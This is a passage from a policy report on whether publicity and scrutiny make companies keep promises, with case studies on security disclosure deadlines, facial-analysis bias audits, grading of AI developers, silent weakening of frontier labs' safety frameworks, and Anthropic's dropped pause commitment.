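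The researcher also cited cases outside the egg industry. American anti-abortion activists seemed to have disrupted the supply of abortions, and opponents of the death penalty had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections. Campaigns had probably led Starbucks and other chains to adopt Fair Trade certification sooner, and prison riots and strikes seemed to have led to new procedures and rules for prisoners.

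These cases are good evidence that outsiders can change what organisations do, but most provide little evidence about enforcing promises. The two supply campaigns made an activity harder to continue, and the prisoners could disrupt the institution from inside. Only the Fair Trade case closely resembles the egg campaigns.

A former egg campaigner who had moved into AI safety raised a more serious objection. In this campaigner's experience, a company gives in when it expects resisting the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. Cage-free eggs add perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the price of one ingredient, so a moderate campaign can easily cost a food company more than switching would. The losses from falling behind in AI may have no obvious limit. On this argument, years of bad publicity have failed to slow the oil industry significantly because selling more oil is worth far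 more to it than a better reputation.

Invented figures illustrate the size of the gap. A food company that spends $20 million a year on eggs would pay $3 million more if cage-free eggs cost 15 per cent extra. If a campaign had a one-in-five chance of costing the company $20 million, the expected loss would be $4 million, so the company would switch. An AI developer that expected a safety delay to cost $5 billion would not give in to the same campaign, because the expected loss would have to be 1,250 times as large to match the cost of the delay.

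The comparison with oil is strongest for demands that threaten a company's main business, such as a halt to training new models. Egg campaigners never asked McDonald's to give up a main part of its business. Publishing test results on time or letting outsiders check them should burden a developer much less than a long delay, so the egg campaigns are a more reasonable guide to those demands. Governments under criticism also tended to concede what threatened their power least.

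The researcher replied that competition can also help campaigners, because if a few months' delay would be so expensive, anything that threatens to slow a company down gives them powerful leverage. The former egg campaigner largely accepted this. But it works only if a campaign can cause a delay, for instance by leading engineers to resign or large customers to suspend their contracts, and letters from the public probably won't cause one. The researcher also suggested that a company with many products, such as Microsoft, might be easier to hurt than one that sells only AI, because customers angry about a chatbot can stop buying its other software.

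The former campaigner also worried about what to ask AI developers to promise. Egg producers have detailed guidelines on what counts as cage-free, and a company can commit to meeting them. In 2023 nobody had settled which safety tests an AI developer should promise to run or who should judge the results. The campaigner noted that food companies readily promise to "care about animal welfare" but resist anything precise enough to hold them to. The campaigner proposed that a trusted body approve tests, so that a developer could promise to run whichever ones the body endorsed, even before the tests existed. Animal groups had already obtained similar pledges, in which companies agreed to use chicken breeds that a certifier would choose once research on them was complete.

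## Publishing faults in named software products

People can agree on a test for some software faults more easily than for AI safety in general, because an outsider can run the product and record what goes wrong, and the maker can do the same. In computer security and facial analysis, outsiders have tested commercial products, privately warned the companies, and then published the results. Most of these companies had made no promise about the fault. Their responses are therefore evidence about whether companies correct published faults, and only indirectly about whether publicity makes companies keep their promises.

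### A deadline for fixing security flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, for example to read someone's messages. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker (the vendor) before telling the public, so that the vendor can write a patch, a correction that users install. In the traditional version, the finder stays silent until the patch is ready, so the vendor controls the timing.

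Google's researchers worked like this for more than a decade. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products, reported that many patches took over six months and some flaws were never fixed (Google Project Zero, 2019).

Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero now gives a vendor 90 days from the private report of a flaw to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch's release, to give users time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway. A vendor that expects to finish by day 104 can ask for a 14-day grace period. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

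In the notation used earlier, p is close to 1, and the vendor knows it from the first day. The threat is credible because the team had extended deadlines in only 10 of about 2,100 cases by mid-2025. The publisher has made a promise that outsiders can check, and vendors plan around it.

Vendors usually meet the deadline. The first row below comes from the team's own summary, and the second from its public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*:

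| Flaws counted | Total | Patched within 90 days | Patched in the grace period | No patch in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| Reported in 2026, deadline passed by 3 November | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

The 2026 numbers are small. Of the six late flaws, one was in a Samsung product and was only two days overdue. The other five were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software, and three of them had waited more than seven months. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists three flaws in BigWave, another Google component, that took about 200 days to fix, and one at Meta that took 148. Google knows better than any other vendor that the team will publish, so its delays suggest that even the certainty of exposure doesn't overcome every engineering or commercial obstacle.

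The pressure on vendors is also unusual because some of it comes from the threat of criminal attacks. Few customers read vulnerability reports or change phones because of one, but publication shows attackers where a weakness is, so a vendor that misses the deadline risks attacks on its customers.

### Did the deadline make vendors faster?

Vendors might have patched most flaws within 90 days without a deadline, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the deadline caused it. Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over a seven-year period and that another released security updates twice as often, but the team chose these two examples itself.

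Early figures also need careful reading. Google (2015) announced in February of that year that vendors had fixed 95 per cent of a group of 73 flaws within 90 days. But the group included only flaws that the team had reported and vendors had fixed since the previous October, so it excluded any that remained unpatched. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, also warned that its results could change because researchers had chosen different products to examine, even if no vendor had changed its behaviour.

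Some vendors prioritized Project Zero's reports over those from people who set no deadline. The team sees this as a reason for everyone to set one. This prioritization also means that Project Zero's record overstates the benefit to users, much as Robertson's estimate for Cambodian factories would if managers moved resources from unpublished standards to published ones.

A better test compares flaws before and after they become public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) does this with records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. It uses a survival model, a statistical method for studying the time until an event, here the release of a patch. The model estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it has not already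 done so, and how that chance changes with disclosure, the severity of the flaw and the type of vendor.

Arora and colleagues found that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of patching a flaw on any given day by nearly two and a half. If disclosure raised that chance from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, for example, the time needed to patch half of such flaws would fall from about 34 days to about 14. They also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source vendors, whose code anyone can read, were faster than others.

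The raw data can give the opposite impression. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software research, plotted data for 2001 to 2003 that the same researchers had shared, and found that the curves did not fit well with the popular belief that disclosure speeds up patches. Differences in severity could explain this. If finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, a simple plot will show faster patches for privately reported flaws, even if publishing any given flaw would have sped up its repair. A model can adjust for recorded severity, but not for everything a finder knew when deciding whether to publish. The estimate is good evidence that publicity made vendors patch faster in the early 2000s, but weaker evidence of how much it does so now.

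### Publication can also arm attackers

Publishing a flaw before users have installed a patch can help attackers harm people who had no part in the delay. None of the earlier cases carried this risk to the same degree, since a report on locked fire exits, for example, doesn't help anyone start a fire.

Project Zero argues that its deadlines have little short-term effect on what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and an attacker who can build the rest could probably have found another way in. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The team admits that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work. Since attackers often know about a flaw before its finder reports it, keeping the flaw secret may protect users less than it seems to.

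That argument relied on attacks being slow and expensive to build. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how AI took half an hour to work out from a patch how to attack unpatched software, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. In spring 2026, a team published a serious flaw in the Linux operating system that it had found with an hour-long AI scan, and Iranian attackers were using it within days. A week later, a researcher who had found a different Linux flaw agreed to keep it secret for five days while the companies that distribute Linux prepared patches. Other people had found it independently, and it became public within hours.

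AI makes publishing a fault more dangerous and keeping it secret less useful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but both make a 90-day wait harder to defend.

One way to reduce the danger is to name a product without describing its flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date about a week after each private report. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explained that many patches go first to other companies, which must build them into the phones and computers they sell. Early notice lets those companies ask for the patch, and it starts public pressure before anyone outside knows how to carry out an attack. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the trial, and Google competes with many of the companies it names.

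Speed can also make patches less thorough, as when a vendor fixes the exact example in a report but leaves a closely related flaw open. Willis (2020) described an earlier policy change in which the team added thorough patches to its goals and decided to withhold details until day 90 by default, even if a patch came sooner. Under that default, taking longer to patch did not keep the details secret any longer, and a vendor had time to look for related flaws before outsiders read about the first one.

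### An audit of facial analysis

The clearest early test of how publicity affects AI companies borrowed its procedure from computer security. Several companies sold services that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The set had similar numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned faces, whereas in the usual test sets as few as 5 per cent of the faces were darker-skinned. It also had a better balance of men and women than those sets.

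"Gender Shades" reports a May 2017 test of how accurately services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, identified gender in photographs of faces. No service misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7 per cent.

The researchers sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results with the companies named on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days, and Megvii after 190.

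Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and a small American firm called Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
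| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors at all on lighter-skinned men, so their services were not poor in general.

This comparison is unusually informative about AI developers because the targets were large technology companies selling AI models, as Microsoft and Amazon still do. No regulator ordered them to fix anything. The researchers could test each service as paying customers, without the company's cooperation, and they used the same photographs before and after to measure the change. They could also examine companies that the first round of publicity had not covered, which nobody has done for egg pledges.

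This is still weak evidence that naming caused the improvement. The comparison covered only three named companies and two others, and the researchers chose neither group at random. They picked the first three partly for their market share. They added Amazon after its sales to police forces came to light, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. So Kairos had felt some of the pressure despite not being named.

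The larger gap is that nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 51 per cent then, it would have improved by about 20 points, as much as Microsoft did, without being named. A difference-in-differences calculation is impossible without 2017 figures for them. The follow-up shows that the named companies, Microsoft, Megvii and IBM, improved a great deal and ended with lower error rates than Amazon and Kairos.

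### Improving only on the published test

A company can raise its score on a test without fixing the fault the test was meant to detect, much as manufacturers switched to unlisted chemicals. Suppose a service fails on many kinds of photographs of darker-skinned women. Its maker could train it on portraits like those in the audit and score much better next time, while the service still failed on blurred images from a security camera.

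Before the second test, the researchers had not released the photographs or given them to any company, so no company could have trained on a copy supplied by the researchers. But the published paper explained how to build a similar set, and IBM did. On its own set, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 17 per cent in the researchers' second test. IBM counted only answers in which its system was at least 99 per cent confident. Both figures may be accurate, but a reader who saw only IBM's would think the problem was nearly solved, which is reason enough to have an outsider repeat the test.

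Later testing found that similar problems remained in related technology. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated 189 facial recognition algorithms from a majority of the industry. One test was whether an algorithm could tell if two photographs showed the same person, which matters more to the police than guessing someone's gender. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Black women often had the highest rates. These results show that repairing one product feature can reveal little about an industry, but they don't show that the three named companies had cheated, since the task was different and most of the algorithms came from other firms.

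The repair created a problem that the audit did not measure. To make its training data more varied, IBM collected faces from photographs on Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use.

### Did the companies act out of self-interest?

The GDELT Project's *Does 'Name And Shame' Really Work For Fighting AI Bias* attributes the companies' response to economics. On this view, naming and shaming works when a fix brings in valuable new customers or suits the company's largest existing ones, such as police and intelligence agencies. The results are consistent with this, since the new versions cut the named companies' overall error on the test by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, giving them a better product to sell to all customers. In the inequality, G was small and may have been negative, because leaving the fault alone saved little and probably lost sales.

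Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the companies had the same commercial reasons before the audit and had not acted on them. They may not have known how bad their results were, in which case the private warning mattered for the information it contained. IBM's new version came two weeks after the newspaper story, so it must have been in preparation before the public heard anything. But Amazon could read the same study from February 2018, and its software still failed on nearly a third of darker-skinned women in August. Knowing about the fault was apparently not enough for Amazon, though it had also had less time than the others. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because once one had announced a fix, the others looked worse for not having one.

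Bigger concessions came in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. By then shareholders, civil rights groups and a US senator had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and federal agencies, and several cities had restricted the technology. The companies also acted during nationwide protests over racism and policing, so the audit's effect cannot be isolated. But people with leverage had taken up its findings, as expected if the weak form of the claim is true.

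### Cheap remedies and overloaded maintainers

Security flaws and biased face classifiers share several features that help publicity get them fixed. An outsider can measure the fault before and after the fix, so the result is harder to dispute than a grade for a whole AI company. The published report names a product that one team is responsible for. The maker knows that someone will follow up, either on a set date or with the same test. It also usually knows how to repair the fault at modest cost, which is not true of every fault in an AI model.

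Recent reports of software security flaws have led to few known patches where repairs have become a burden on the people who must make them. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12 per cent.

Many of those reports were recent, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Project Zero's. An earlier count allows a fairer comparison. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws that the company had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39 per cent of them would have had a known patch more than five months later. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing, and some reports may be false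 alarms, because no outside firm checked about 63 per cent of them before they went out. But the gap between 39 per cent and Project Zero's usual results is so wide that these factors are unlikely to explain all of it.

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, so they were not ignoring them. Their time is limited, and a deadline doesn't give them more, just as publication did little for the small Cambodian factories that could not afford to comply. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for sustained investment in automated repair because AI now finds flaws faster than people fix them.

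Anthropic's own rules are in tension. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* said that the company followed the industry's 90-day convention. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy sets shorter targets of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, which makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws. But the policy also promises to send reports only as fast as maintainers can absorb them, a sensible limit if nobody is free to write the patches. By November, Anthropic had a list of about 38,000 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed fewer than 6,400 of them.

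## AI companies' safety promises and the groups that grade them

Frontier AI developers have made many explicit safety promises since 2023, unlike the companies in the facial analysis audits, which had promised nothing about error rates. Several outside groups now grade these developers at regular intervals. If steady scrutiny can make companies keep voluntary promises, it should do so here. So far, most developers have kept publishing safety documents but have weakened many of the promises in them.

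### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

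Some of these are too vague to be commitments in the sense used here. For instance, the signatories agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has done that.

The promises that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, later joined by a few more, committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and companies were not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

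Most of the companies that had no framework yet published one close to the deadline. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists twelve developers that have published a framework, seven of them for the first time between 3 and 17 February 2025. No law required a framework at the time, though companies could see European rules coming. The clustering is good evidence that a public promise with a deadline can get companies to publish a document. However, Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had signed at Seoul, still had no framework in June 2026.

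### What outsiders could confirm about the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the public documents of all 16 signatories. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

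OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 53 per cent score reflects what companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, and just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero on that commitment, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. Some commitments also didn't fit every signatory, since a few mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

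A score from a single date also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did. For example, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would report on its models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a report after about six months on what each company did, partly to show whether the promise changed its behavior.

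### Two sets of grades over time

A Stanford-led team of academic researchers started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to how people use them. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in the 2025 edition.

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence in the series that grading changes what companies do. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked developers to submit reports, and the average developer disclosed information on about 17 indicators that it had not made public before. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

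The other long-running series covers more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from a nonprofit that campaigns over the risks of advanced AI, so it is not a neutral grader, although an outside panel of seven experts awards the marks. The latest edition uses 37 indicators in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. These are the overall grades:

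| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

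The three leading companies improved after the first edition and then levelled off. OpenAI's apparent fall in 2026 means little, because its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 points short of a C+. xAI's fall is larger, and 2026 was the first time since the first edition that it did not return the institute's survey. But the institute added two indicators that year, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, so a grade could have dropped even if the company had changed nothing.

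### Better disclosure and safer conduct

A developer can improve its score on the transparency index without making any model safer, because the index measures only disclosure. The safety index includes some evidence of conduct, such as models' results on safety tests that outsiders designed. But it relies mainly on what companies say about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful.

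Companies get better grades for information sharing than for existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In 2026, Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a B− and a D+, and Google DeepMind a B− and a D. Answering the institute's own survey counts towards the information-sharing grade.

A company can rise in the rankings while weakening its most important promise, because the overall grade averages many things. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth in 2026, and the institute praised its new framework for giving more detail on how it identifies risks. Zhu reports that in the same revision Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old version already let Meta reduce a model's risk before releasing it, so the practical difference may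 be smaller than the wording suggests. The institute did criticise Meta, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause.

Neither series can show what developers would have done without grading. The graders cover nearly every leading developer, so there is no ungraded group for comparison. New laws also arrived during the same period, and several companies published fuller frameworks in 2026 as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Flat grades don't prove that grading failed either, since competition might have pushed safety standards down further without it. Graders could help answer this by scoring some indicators privately for a year or two before publishing them. They could then compare published and unpublished indicators, as researchers did with standards in garment factories.

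### Changes that companies did not point out

An annual grade can also miss a promise that disappears between editions. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve developers' safety frameworks that could still be found and compared successive versions line by line. The Midas Project was already logging unannounced edits to such policies, but nobody had measured how common such edits were.

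The comparison covers 710 commitment instances in twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu defines a commitment more loosely than this report does, counting any statement that binds the company to a practice, from "we must" down to "we may". Zhu classifies each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document or to a list of recommendations. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as additions.

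A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Changing "we will" to "we may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Zhu then read the company's own account of each revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that account would learn of the change. There were three possible answers:

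- The change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment, or a group of commitments that includes it, had moved in this direction.
- It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment or its group without saying how it changed. Microsoft told readers that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, for example, when it had gone from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve.
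- It is silent if the account does not point to the change at all.

The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Zhu counted 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with an account. Of these, 140 were announced, 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 64 per cent (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the fully silent ones, is 30 per cent (118 of 392).

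| Revision | Date of newer version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
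| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Because these revisions have no rate, the headline figures exclude xAI, which explained less than any other company.

Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the next version of its policy left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion. OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress substantially faster than the 2020–2024 pace, "e.g. 2x". It dropped the figure and the dates, and told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions.

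### Which way the promises moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share is 70 per cent if commitments that were both weakened and strengthened are excluded. If the 173 new commitments are included, the 230 make up just under half of all 479 material changes. Every change counts equally in these figures, whether it affects a minor reporting duty or a promise to stop training.

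Companies were less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they did not fully announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, because the people who write accounts of the changes may be more interested in what they have added.

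This finding depends on how strict the reader is. On the lenient measure, the rates are 33 per cent for weakenings and 30 per cent for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies mentioned the general area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but were less likely to make clear what had happened when the change was a weakening. The test behind the 70 and 52 per cent figures (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although many come from the same document, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

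Since January 2026, California's transparency law has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it. With so few revisions, and different companies in the two groups, this is weak evidence about whether the law made any difference.

The reliance on AI coders is a bigger weakness. Claude helped with the first pass over all 710 rows, and other runs of Claude performed the reliability checks. Zhu settled the disputed rows and was the only human coder. The checks therefore show that Claude models apply the rulebook fairly consistently, but not that a second person would agree with the codes. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is also one of the companies under study.

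Two other Claude models agreed with 76 per cent of a sample of Zhu's final codes for whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Corrected for chance, this agreement is below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so it is much safer to quote.

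### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a law requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment, and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Neither California nor the European Union requires this. California asks companies to explain why a framework changed, and the European code of practice calls for signatories to keep a changelog describing how and why it changed. A company can satisfy both with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive", which leaves readers to find out which requirements changed.

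A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also satisfy the duty. Zhu traced one revision for which Anthropic had published a redline, which marked all five material changes. Without it, the company's two written summaries would not have fully announced two of the five. The weakness of a redline is that it marks a corrected comma and a cancelled promise in the same way.

In terms of the inequality, such a duty would raise the chance that outsiders notice a withdrawal, and so raise the expected loss from withdrawing. It would not give outsiders more leverage over the company. It might also encourage companies to make vague promises in the first place, since they would rarely have to change them materially.

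### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models.

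The company began weakening the promise long before removing it. In October 2024, it replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. The company still promised to pause the training of a sufficiently capable model until it had adequate security.

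Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, and Google DeepMind followed that September.

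Journalists did notice some of this. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first ASL-3 model without fully defining ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to define it first. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that it had changed the system in October 2024, but it did not restore the promise.

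On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0, the company will delay development as needed, but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. The new version divides the old safeguards into those Anthropic will maintain whatever others do, such as its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and those it recommends for the whole industry.

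### The company's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high, so it had only weak evidence for persuading others to act. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

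These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic paused and others did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, while less careful companies took the lead. The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic says the old policy worked in some respects. It pushed the company to build better filters against dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In place of the pause, Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. The company calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared", so little besides the risk of embarrassment holds it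 to them.

The critics' most basic objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic cancelled its promise as that moment approached. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the retreat across the industry as a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse its decision. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

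Williams and Freund, at the research group GovAI, think the pledge was useful even if Anthropic was never likely to act on it, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They argue that Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it calls the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without publishing similar reports, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

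Williams and Freund narrowly supported Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. They thought the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. This is a fair defence of dropping a promise that the company would not have kept. It is less reassuring to anyone who had relied on the promise, and they say Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding.

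Anthropic was also less open about the details than about the main decision. Its account of the revision runs to more than 14,000 words, but the company did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes, and it did not announce 27 of those 58 at all. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company's version history includes a redline for the revisions just before and after version 3.0, but not for version 3.0 itself.

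### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed training its next model, which was close to what it had once promised. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any specific incident or concern. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

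Anthropic can point to real sacrifices. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of any lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such steps spread through competition for talent. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, job applicants have leverage over AI developers that egg campaigners never had over supermarkets.

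Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the sceptical view. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also already told investors, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft of its model weights. It described the delay there as a business risk, then five weeks later presented it as an example of responsible behaviour.

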